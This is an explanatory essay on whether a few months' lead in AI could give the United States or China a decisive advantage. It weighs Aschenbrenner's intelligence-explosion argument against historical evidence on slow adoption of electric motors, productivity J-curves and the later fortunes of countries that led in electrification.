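# Productivity J-curves, slow adoption and whether a short AI lead could be decisive

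## Why do some say a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, and others that it could not?

The United States and China are the two leading builders of artificial intelligence (AI), and American companies have usually been ahead. A capability lead is the number of months by which one country or company has AI of a given ability before its nearest rival. Some writers and officials expect the first builder of AI well beyond human ability to gain military and economic power so quickly that a rival a few months behind never catches up. Others note that electric power and computers raised productivity only after firms had spent years reorganising around them, and infer that AI's benefits will come too slowly for a few months to decide a contest between great powers. A government that believes a few months could be decisive has a reason to race and to accept dangers it would otherwise refuse.

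### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known argument that a few months' lead could be decisive comes from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI smarter than people. The argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do the intellectual work of a human expert. It requires AGI to do the job of an AI researcher, but not to cut hair or run a biology laboratory. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* describes the researcher's job as reading papers, having ideas, coding experiments to test them and interpreting the results. All of that happens on a computer, and because the AI researcher is software, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Aschenbrenner estimates that these would be equivalent to 100 million human researchers,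 compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory when he wrote.

He estimates that better algorithms were already making AI about half an order of magnitude more efficient each year, a factor of a little over three. Ten years at that rate would compound to five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. He thinks automated researchers could make those ten years' worth of improvements in a year or less, and that the result would be superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than any person. Such a burst of progress is usually called an intelligence explosion.

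Aschenbrenner estimates that a millionfold increase in researchers would speed up research only tenfold, because experiments need chips and there would be no more chips than the human researchers had. He expects the automated researchers to partly compensate by choosing experiments better and getting them right the first time. He answers the worry that ideas get harder to find with a rough calculation. At the trend rate, algorithms improve 100-fold in four years, while the research staff of a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold over a similar period. If the last 100-fold gain made it possible to run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next needs only ten times the effort, progress would sustain itself. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may take a couple of years to automate.

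The calculation leans heavily on a guess about headcount, and a later model is less confident. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 20% chance that ten or more years of AI progress fit into one year, and about 60% for three or more. (Its yardstick is total AI progress, a stricter one than Aschenbrenner's, which counts algorithms alone.)

Early critics disputed that machines could do research at all. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that language models could not reason, citing a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. That criticism has held up poorly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay urging a slowdown, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly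 because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If ten years of progress happened in one year, a rival three months behind would be the equivalent of two and a half years behind at the old pace.

Aschenbrenner argues that the owner of a superintelligent system would gain power by using it to speed up other fields. He expects robotics to be solved early because he regards it as mainly a software problem, and robots would then staff factories that build more robots. Economic growth could reach 30% a year or more. Weapons research would also speed up, with a century of military progress taking less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give as large a military advantage as the American-led coalition's technology gave it over Iraq in 1991. Situational Awareness argues that this advantage might hold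 even against nuclear-armed rivals, because better sensors could find hidden submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. This claim doesn't depend on building an economy of robot factories, which would take longer than a few months. He suggests that the first superintelligences might be decisive on their own, before anyone has deployed them broadly, through hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, or new biological weapons. Each of these uses of AI needs few people and little reorganisation to affect the balance of power.

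Aschenbrenner's essay contains an industrial argument, which depends on a lead of years, and a narrow one, which depends on a lead of only months. Evidence that economies absorb new technology slowly counts heavily against the industrial argument but may not undermine the narrow one. Aschenbrenner concedes there are "many frictions that could slow things down", but he expects military competition to force governments to remove the barriers they themselves created.

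### The view in government and at the laboratories

American officials now speak in similar terms, usually without explaining how a better model would lead to victory. When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, President Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

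Amodei says a little more about how a lead could be decisive. He would let AI companies in democracies slow down for safety, but only by the amount of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects got ahead, he writes in a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024. He wanted a lead of about two years, so that the leader could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Amodei's company, Anthropic, hopes that democracies will secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race.

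In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates the American research lead at a few months but gives it little weight, because a rival could close most of the gap overnight by stealing or copying the models. He trusts the American advantage in computing power more, estimating that the United States has about nine times as much as China. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers. This advantage comes from quantity, and a few months more or less at the frontier would hardly change it.

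### What "decisive" means

The standard term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

A decisive strategic advantage is very hard to achieve. The ability to destroy a rival is not enough, because domination may require safety from every existing and future attack, according to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*. The advantage needed also depends on the opposition. A weapon that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

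The American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 shows how hard the definition is to apply, even with hindsight. In Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had been willing to bomb Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry, and would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Bostrom that an AI whose abilities grew quickly enough could give its owner a decisive advantage, especially if few people expected it. Without such speed, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

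In a contest between two great powers, a decisive advantage can mean a superiority that falls short of world domination but is large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals before they can undo it. A rival can undo even a large advantage by catching up, finding a countermeasure or retaliating before the leader has used it.

The superiority also doesn't have to be military at first. Forethought considers whether one country could outgrow all the others economically once AI lets it turn output into more labour and more labour into more output. The objection the author finds most convincing is that other countries can copy each technology the leader has to invent.

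### The objection, and the links between a model and power

The objection is that a lead in models is not yet a lead in economic output or military force. To turn a better model into drones, Bauschard points out, someone still has to design the aircraft, source the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers, organise the units and move them to where the fighting is. Organisations must also change how they work before they get much out of a new tool, and their rivals keep improving in the meantime. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, give an example of how quickly the gap in models can close. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model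 of the same kind. If a breakthrough reaches the other side in four months and an army needs years to absorb it, the lead will be gone before the army can use it.

Arbel and Tokson admit one possible exception, AI that improves itself and so widens its own lead. They doubt such a lead would last, because returns to research usually diminish, chips and electricity limit progress, and a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. They assume this would happen before the leader had done anything irreversible, which Aschenbrenner disputes.

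Bauschard, borrowing a term from competitive debate, calls Amodei's case an incomplete link chain. The chain from building a better model to beating a rival has four links, and a real advantage at one link can be worthless at the next.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | One side has AI clearly better than its rival's | The pace of AI research, and how fast rivals copy it |
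| Deployment | Companies, agencies or military units put that AI to real work | How fast users took up electric motors, computers and now AI; whether AI can do the reorganising itself |
| Output or force | The work yields more goods, better weapons or greater military effect | Productivity records; the experience of armed forces with new technology; wartime codebreaking |
| A position rivals cannot undo | The gain survives attempts to copy it, counter it or strike back | The later fortunes of early leaders in electrification; whether early leads compound |

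The historical case against a quick victory is strongest on deployment and output. It bears much less on capability, where recent news has mostly supported Aschenbrenner's view. A narrow channel would be a way to turn capability into military force with very little deployment.

### The economic terms

Economists have their own vocabulary for the middle of this chain, and a neighbourhood bakery is enough to explain it.

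A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions in the sectors using it. Electricity, for example, powers bakery mixers, dentists' drills and lifts, each of which is a separate invention. A bread slicer doesn't qualify, however good it is, because it only slices bread. The argument from history depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, as electricity is.

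Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in measured capital and labour does not explain. The standard calculation subtracts what extra equipment and extra work should have contributed, each weighted by its share of income:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose the bakery sells 5% more bread than last year. It has 6% more equipment, and a third of its income goes to capital, so the equipment accounts for 2 percentage points of the growth. Its staff work 1.5% more hours, and two thirds of its income goes to labour, so the extra hours account for 1 point. The remaining 2 points are TFP growth. The bakers may have found a better order for the morning's work, but some of the growth could also be an error in measuring the ovens, because TFP is whatever the measured inputs don't explain.

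Now the bakery buys software that takes orders online. On the first morning orders come in, but nobody has baked for them. The owner has to redraw the baking schedule, put a packing table by the door and teach the staff to work from a screen. These are complementary investments, meaning the new layouts, processes, skills and equipment an organisation needs before it can benefit from a new technology. They can easily cost more than the software, which is mostly a nuisance until the owner has made them.

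A buyer would pay more for a bakery whose staff and schedule already suit online orders than for one with the same ovens and software that has not yet put the software to use. The difference is intangible capital, which means valuable assets without physical form, such as trained staff, redesigned processes and software know-how. Official accounts record the ovens but miss most of the intangible capital. This omission causes the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity growth first understates true growth and later overstates it.

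Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to most of those who could use it. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its large effects on output or military power. It includes both the wait for others to adopt the technology and the time each of them needs to reorganise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent among those who expect a long adoption lag for AI. Diffusion can hurt the leading country if it is slow at home, because the country then waits longer for any benefit from its better models, or if it is quick across the border, because a rival then has similar models before that wait is over.

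## Why did electric motors take decades to raise factory productivity?

The electric motor is the standard example of a long adoption lag. American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with one in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, but their productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a short 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). In a longer work, *Computer and Dynamo*, David wrote that people in 1900 might well have said they saw dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". "Everywhere" was a slight exaggeration. At the turn of the century only 3% of American homes used electric lighting, and motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's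 work.

David argued that a manufacturer gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came from rebuilding the factory around motors, and few owners would scrap a factory that still worked.

### Four ways to drive a factory

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used the engineering journals of the time to work out what changed on the factory floor. For most of the nineteenth century, a single water wheel or steam engine powered a factory. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran up through holes in the floors, which could also let fire spread. All the shafting turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use,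 and turning it took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. When a main shaft broke, a whole room or even the factory stopped.

This system favoured tall buildings because stacking the floors kept every machine close to the engine (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002, *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*). But the buildings had to be strong enough to hold heavy machinery on their upper floors.

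The first manufacturers to adopt electricity put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill benefited from drawing its power from a dam upriver, but work inside went on as before. Electricity also saved small workshops money, because their steam engines burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal to do the work a large engine could do with as little as 1.5, according to Devine's longer report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. In large factories, steam usually remained cheaper.

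In 1891 an engineer named H. C. Spaulding proposed dividing the machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft, an arrangement engineers called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, which had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops, were probably the first large example. A manager could now stop one department, or keep one working late, without affecting the shafts in the rest of the plant. The short shafts could also point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six separate wings, which would have been very awkward to reach with belts from a central shaft. Many owners also paid less for fire insurance once they no longer needed holes in the walls and floors. Within each group, though, the machines still stood along a shaft, which turned whenever any of them was working.

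Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% fuel saving reduced total cost by less than 1%.

The last step was unit drive, a separate motor on every machine. It eliminated the shafts, so factories could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. A worker could stop, repair or move one machine without disturbing the others. With the belts gone, cranes could travel overhead, and lamps and skylights could light the floor properly. Machines also ran at a steadier speed, because belts had tended to slip under load.

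Unit drive also removed the main reason for building factories with several floors. Wires could carry power across a wide site with little loss, and the building no longer had to support heavy shafting. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the result as a lightly built, single-storey factory, with machines in a line and materials moving steadily from one end to the other. Group drive had already let factories shut down individual departments and plan their buildings more freely, but it did not let them position each machine freely.

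Unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, was expensive. Machines in a group rarely needed full power at the same moment, so one moderately sized motor could drive them all. With unit drive, each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large. Owners accepted the expense because they expected more output. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports of electric driving and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. These men were enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, and factories with disappointing results had less reason to report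 them. A gain of 20 to 30% is therefore probably too high for an average factory, though even a third of it would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

### What the figures show

Devine's data cover the whole change. In the table, both productivity measures are set to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per unit of capital | Output per hour worked |
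|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 1889 | under 1% | 77.5 | 126.8 |
| 1899 | 5% | 69.9 | 146.2 |
| 1909 | 25% | 59.4 | 166.5 |
| 1919 | 53% | 48.9 | 186.6 |
| 1929 | 78% | 74.5 | 321.5 |

Output per unit of capital halved in the forty years after 1879, regained half of the loss in the next ten, and by 1948 had passed its 1879 level. Spending on motors that did not yet justify their cost can't be the main reason for the fall, because more than half of it came before 1899, when motors still supplied only 5% of the power. The recovery is much better evidence for David's argument, because it came in the decade when unit drive became the usual system.

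David and Wright report that manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Devine's figures allow a rough check. Between 1919 and 1929 output grew 5.1% a year, capital grew 0.7% and hours worked fell 0.5%. If a third of income goes to capital and two thirds to labour, as in the bakery example:

TFP growth = 5.1 − (1/3 × 0.7) − (2/3 × −0.5) ≈ 5.2% a year

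In the previous decade, output had grown 3.5% a year, but capital had grown 5.5% and hours 2.3%, so the same calculation gives almost no TFP growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and find that productivity growth tended to be lower then than at other times. The slow years lasted long enough to hold down the average for the whole era.

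The surge was also broad, with productivity growth accelerating in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing groups. The exception was transport equipment, which had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. David and Wright take this breadth as a sign of a common cause, since separate inventions in separate industries would have produced more uneven gains.

Part of the recovery in capital productivity was an accounting effect. Factories that bought electricity no longer needed their own boilers and generators, so this capital moved from the manufacturers' accounts to those of the power companies. But this effect was too small to explain the surge. When David and Wright count purchased energy as an input, TFP growth still rises by about 5 percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s.

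### What caused the delay

David and Wright blame the slow pace before the 1920s largely on old factories that were still serviceable. To get the full benefit of unit drive, a manufacturer would have had to write off a working steam engine and sound shafting that were already paid for, and often the building too. Many instead added motors to the equipment they had, which limited what the motors could do.

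The horsepower figures in Devine's longer report support this explanation. Between 1899 and 1909 manufacturers added about 4.1 million horsepower of electric motors, but also 4.0 million horsepower of steam engines that drove machinery directly. Sixteen years after the first factory motor, firms were still expanding the old system almost as fast as the new one. The steam total barely fell over the next decade, then dropped by 40% in the 1920s, when business conditions encouraged firms to build new plants.

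Electricity was also expensive or hard to get in the early years. In 1909 manufacturers generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity on site, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it. Over that decade, power companies installed large steam turbines, merged small local systems into regional networks and freed themselves from most town-level regulation. Their inflation-adjusted rates fell substantially between 1914 and 1917, and David and Wright argue that factory electrification began to gain real momentum in those years.

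However, the price of power can't have mattered equally to everyone. Power was such a small part of a product's cost that a large manufacturer expecting even a 10% gain in output should have been willing to pay double for it. The power companies probably made more difference to small firms, which could not afford their own generators and had often rented space in buildings where the landlord supplied power from a shaft. Devine reports that in some cities these firms were the main source of new demand. They were also often moving into new buildings, so they had no old system to write off.

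The third obstacle was a lack of know-how. Engineers were debating unit drive by 1895, and in 1901 Crocker reported large gains in output, but manufacturers lacked suitable machines and people who knew how to lay out a plant around them. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their models to individual motors, and the engineer F. B. Duncan called for "a complete re-design of present machine tools". Machines built for unit drive probably did not come into wide use until after the First World War. The cheapest and simplest motors ran on alternating current and could not vary their speed well, so they suited only factories that had moved to specialised machines running at nearly constant speeds. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer thought it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the details of a plant.

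Power companies supplied some of the expertise that factories lacked. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to install them free. Sarah Sheridan, who ran its sales department, sent engineers to help customers use the motors well, because installing them did not guarantee higher output.

The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting. About forty years passed between the first factory motor in 1883 and the productivity surge of the 1920s. But the direct-current motors available before 1885 usually had less than one horsepower, and large power networks, turbines and suitable machine tools all came later. Engineers were still improving the technology for much of those forty years. Once better motors and the supporting technology were available and firms were building new plants anyway, the gains came within about a decade.

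### How much of the surge came from motors?

The supply of labor to American factories also changed greatly at the same time. More than a million Europeans a year had immigrated in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this immigration, and Congress then sharply restricted it by law in the early 1920s. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than they had been ten years earlier. Employers could no longer count on a steady supply of low-wage immigrants, so they hired more carefully, and their workers stayed longer.

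David and Wright think the change in the labour market was largely independent of electrification, but that the two reinforced each other. An electrified plant with a continuous flow of work needed reliable staff because it was easy to disrupt. Separate motors also gave individual workers more scope to specialise and use their judgement. As evidence, they note that industries with faster growth in output per unit of capital also tended to have faster growth in output per hour. If firms had merely replaced expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital should have done worse where output per hour rose most.

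A factory owner in 1925 had cheap power, better machines, easy conditions for investment and high wages that made reorganisation urgent. Had wages stayed low, motors might have taken longer to raise productivity. These conditions matter to anyone using the motor as a guide to other technologies. David's 1990 article statistically tied about half of the acceleration in TFP to growth in "secondary" electric motors, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of it. David and Wright treat these motors as a proxy for unit drive. This is a correlation, and industries that bought many motors were often also building new plants and installing new machinery.

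Other economists have questioned whether electricity was a general-purpose technology (GPT) at all. Moser and Nicholas (2004) tested the claim with patents that belonged to publicly traded companies in the 1920s and, according to Petralia (2018), rejected it. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) used patent data on electrical and electronic technologies from 1860 to 1930 and reached the opposite conclusion, so the answer seems to depend on which patents one counts and how. Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007), in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that patents are the wrong tool for studying productivity. Using long-run statistical relationships in Swedish industry, they found that electrification clearly raised energy productivity, meaning output per unit of energy, in broad branches that used electricity for several purposes. Their evidence is useful but limited,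 because energy was such a small part of costs. The patent dispute is mostly about whether electricity prompted inventions in many other fields, but a manufacturer could rearrange a factory around motors without patenting anything.

Ristuccia and Solomou raise a more basic challenge. Their 2002 paper tried to separate the long-run trend in American labour productivity from booms and slumps, and on that basis the 5% annual growth of the 1920s looks much less like a permanent change. They estimate that the underlying growth rate rose by only about one percentage point, mostly between 1906 and 1924, which is too early for unit drive to explain all of it. David and Wright deny that the business cycle produced the surge. They fitted trend lines to labour productivity and found growth of 1.5% a year before the war and 5.1% in the 1920s, but a line fitted to ten years can't distinguish a long boom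 from a new trend.

Averaging the poor war decade with the boom that followed reduces the problem. In Devine's figures, output per hour grew 3.3% a year from 1909 to 1929, against 1.4% over the previous twenty years. The acceleration is smaller when measured this way, but still large. The sudden break in 1919 is less certain, and some of the gains from electrification probably arrived earlier and more gradually than in the usual account.

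In a later paper, *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou are more sceptical about the theory as a whole. They compared factory electricity use in five countries and found that the strong American link with productivity did not extend reliably to Britain, France, Germany and Japan. (In 2002 they had found a link in every country they studied except Germany.) They also found that, among 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, those that increased their electricity use per worker the most did not have much faster growth in output per worker (the correlation was only 0.22). This second test is weaker than it looks, because if firms need years to reorganise after adopting electricity, we should not expect both kinds of growth in the same five years. The international comparison is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that electrification made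 large gains possible but did not guarantee them.

In 1999, David and Wright warned against using the motor's history to predict when computers would raise productivity. Computers had spread in their early years at almost the same rate as secondary motors had between 1899 and 1914, but they thought this was more likely a coincidence than a sign of the same mechanism. The history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow, or when, because that depended on decisions firms and governments had yet to make. By the same reasoning, the forty years between the first factory motor and the surge can't be used as a forecast for AI. The causes of the delay are a better guide. The most important of them, the cost of scrapping factories that still worked, applies to AI only where using it well means replacing something equally expensive.

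## Did countries that led in electrification keep an industrial advantage?

American factories adopted electricity ten to fifteen years before British, German and Japanese ones. If leading in a general-purpose technology gives a country a lasting advantage over its rivals, a head start that long should have produced one. American industry was already far ahead of British industry before it had electric motors, and it stayed ahead for decades, but the additional lead it gained while electrifying disappeared in under twenty years.

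### Three different leads

A country could lead in inventing electrical technology, manufacturing the equipment or using electricity across its industry, but no country clearly led in all three.

The inventions behind electrification came from several countries. In London in 1831, Michael Faraday discovered how to produce a current with a moving magnet. Werner Siemens demonstrated an improved dynamo in Berlin in 1866, and in 1871 Zénobe Gramme, a Belgian working in Paris, presented a generator suited to industry. Germany was the strongest exporter of electrical equipment before the First World War, thanks to Siemens's company and its rival AEG. The main American makers, General Electric and Westinghouse, had a huge home market.

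The American lead in using electricity was much clearer. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) estimate that for most of the period between the wars, American manufacturers used about three times as much electricity per employee as British or German ones. Supply was part of the reason. The United States was early to build large regional power networks, especially in the Midwest, as David and Wright note in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), citing *Networks of Power*, Thomas Hughes's comparison of electricity supply in the three countries.

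| Country | Invention | Making equipment | Using electricity in factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Edison sold power from 1882 | Large makers with a large home market | Motors supplied 53% of the power for machinery in 1919 and 78% in 1929 |
| Germany | Siemens's dynamo, 1866 | Leading exporter before 1914 | Electricity per worker in 1925 was near the American level of 1912 |
| Britain | Faraday's discovery, 1831 | Behind Germany and the United States | About level with Germany in 1925 |
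| Japan | Borrowed its technology | Made more of its own small motors from the 1920s | Motor capacity per worker in 1929 was near the American level of 1918 |

Germany's lead in electrical invention and equipment did not guarantee a lasting industrial advantage. Output per worker in German manufacturing grew 2.1% a year from 1885 to 1913 and 2.8% from 1925 to 1938. Ristuccia and Solomou could not statistically distinguish the later rate from those of earlier periods of strong growth, and it was too slow to make up for the growth lost during the First World War and its aftermath. But Germany had also lost the war, gone through hyperinflation and then cut itself off from much of world trade. Without these disruptions, its electrical industry might have done more for the rest of its economy.

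### Britain's late start

Before 1914, small companies kept entering the British electricity business to supply direct current, which was hard to send over long distances. The main exception was a regional network in north-east England. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926 to organise a national system, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933.

British factories then electrified quickly. Ristuccia and Solomou estimate that electricity use in 1935 was 2.6 times its 1923 level in British factories and 1.7 times its 1923 level in American ones.

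Whether Britain caught up depends on the measure. David and Wright report that by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread about as far in British manufacturing as in American. In a later paper, Ristuccia and Solomou object that British, German, French and Japanese factories in the mid-1930s used only as much electricity per worker as American ones had in 1920. They suggest both findings could hold because electricity had reached a wide range of British factories, but each worker had much less of it than an American worker did.

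British manufacturers also had less reason to use a lot of power. In 1935 they paid about 1.65 American cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly 50% more than American manufacturers, who had cheap coal and oil. Relative to electricity, labour cost at least twice as much in the United States as in Britain, France, Germany or Japan. American manufacturers would therefore have had reason to use more power per worker even if Britain had electrified at the same time.

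Britain's productivity gains were modest. Its manufacturing TFP grew 0.6% a year between 1873 and 1913 and 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. American manufacturing TFP grew 0.7% a year from 1889 to 1909 and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. Comparing these rates overstates the American lead, because the 1920s were an exceptional decade for the United States and the later British period includes the Depression. American TFP growth fell to just under 2% a year between 1929 and 1937, which brings the average for 1919 to 1937 down to about 3.8%, still twice the British rate.

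In other respects the British gains looked much like the American ones. Capital per unit of output fell in every group of manufacturing industries between 1924 and 1937, after rising for more than half a century. TFP also grew faster after 1929, while the grid was being built, than in the previous five years. David and Wright take these similarities as evidence that electricity contributed to the gains in both countries.

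### Why Britain adopted faster but gained less

A country that adopts a technology late can skip much of the leader's trial and error. By the time Britain built its grid, its power companies and manufacturers could buy turbines, motors and machine tools that others had spent decades improving. The economist Thorstein Veblen wrote of "the penalties of taking the lead", and Alexander Gerschenkron later wrote similarly of "the advantages of economic backwardness". David and Wright think theorists of general-purpose technologies have largely overlooked this difference between leaders and followers.

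The follower's gains can also come sooner. British productivity growth picked up in the 1920s, when factories there used no more electricity per worker than American ones had before the First World War. Ristuccia and Solomou conclude that the benefits arrived much faster than the usual theory implies. Even in the United States, the wait may have been shorter than the standard account suggests. *Powering Up Productivity*, by Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, compares industries by their energy needs and places by their distance from early hydroelectric plants, and finds rapid gains in labour productivity.

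Japanese industry was even less tied to steam. Its cotton spinners were using electric motors by 1903 at the latest, and many small weaving workshops had never been able to afford a steam engine. With small electric motors, they went straight from hand looms to power looms. In the 1920s, after a Swedish trust drove Japanese matches out of foreign markets, small match factories avoided ruin by installing German-designed machines that a small motor could drive. The historian Ryoshin Minami, whom David and Wright rely on for Japan, judged that by 1930 the change to electric power was more complete there than in the United States, although Japan had been "entirely dependent on borrowed technology".

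In Minami's figures, Japanese manufacturing TFP grew 2.9% a year from 1908 to 1938, slightly faster than the American rate of 2.5% over nearly the same years. The timing is much less certain. Minami's figures show TFP growing fastest in the 1920s, but Ristuccia and Solomou find that output per worker grew only 0.4% a year from 1916 to 1927 and then 3.1% a year until 1938. If they are right, the Japanese gains came about a decade after the American ones, as the British gains did.

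Lateness alone can't explain why Britain gained so little, because Japan was also late. Wages can't explain it either. High wages helped push American employers to reorganise, but between 1913 and 1924 manufacturing wages rose about 4.5% a year relative to wholesale prices in both Britain and the United States. American TFP growth then rose by almost 5 percentage points, and British TFP growth by little more than one.

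David and Wright look to management and schooling to explain the difference. American manufacturers had long experience of paying high wages, and many were already changing how they hired and kept workers. They could also draw on a growing supply of high-school graduates. Following research by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, David and Wright argue that employers wanted people who could read and calculate well enough to take instruction on the factory floor, adapt to repeated changes in routine and work reliably on a fast, closely linked production line. Finishing high school was a sign that someone could do this, though employers did not particularly need what graduates had learned in class. In Britain the old apprenticeships were declining in the same decade, and new technical schools did not take their place.

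This explanation is plausible, but nobody in this debate has measured how much of the gap it accounts for. Britain in the 1920s also had an overvalued pound, shrinking export markets and expensive power. A comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of the schools from these other factors.

### How much of the American lead came from electricity?

Between 1890 and 1913, an American manufacturing worker produced about twice as much as a British one, according to Ristuccia and Solomou's 2002 paper. The ratio rose to 2.5 by 1922, stayed there until the end of the decade, and returned to about 2 in the 1930s.

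American factories had hardly any electric motors in 1889, so electrification can't have caused their original two-to-one lead over Britain. At the peak, American workers produced 150% more than British workers. Since they already produced 100% more before electrification, electricity can account for at most 50 percentage points of the peak lead. Its contribution was probably smaller, because the ratio rose between 1913 and 1922, when the war and its aftermath held Britain back. The lead later narrowed partly because American output per worker fell during the Depression, while British output per worker grew 2.5% a year from 1929 to 1937.

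The older and larger part of the lead lasted much longer. David and Wright cite the economic historian Stephen Broadberry, the usual authority on the subject, for the widening of the American lead over both Britain and Germany in the 1920s. Ristuccia and Solomou accept his view that cheap energy helped American manufacturers and probably continued to do so for the rest of the twentieth century. The United States would have had its coal and oil whether or not it had electrified first.

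### Ding's theory of diffusion and power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has turned this kind of history into a theory of how one country replaces another as the leading economic power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself, and that the large productivity gains come from using it in most of the economy. The country that spreads it most widely through its own economy should therefore pull ahead, even if another country invented it. Ding's theory opposes the older "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries.

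In his account, a country is good at this when it has a broad supply of people with the relevant engineering skills. "It is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most", he writes in a passage quoted in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview. Engineering courses turn what the first users learned into standard practice, which makes the technology easier for others to adopt.

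His historical evidence comes from three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain in the first industrial revolution.** France produced many of the major breakthroughs too, but Britain had more people with a working knowledge of mechanics, some of whom had learned it at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. The famous cotton industry accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity, according to a review of the book by Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*.
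- **The United States from 1870 to 1913.** Germany led in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. The United States trained more mechanical engineers, and its manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries.
- **Japan in the late twentieth century.** Japanese productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it at one point, and Japanese companies led in consumer electronics. But growth stalled in the 1990s. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding explains that Japan kept pace with the United States in TFP growth in the industries that made information technology and fell far behind in those that used it heavily.

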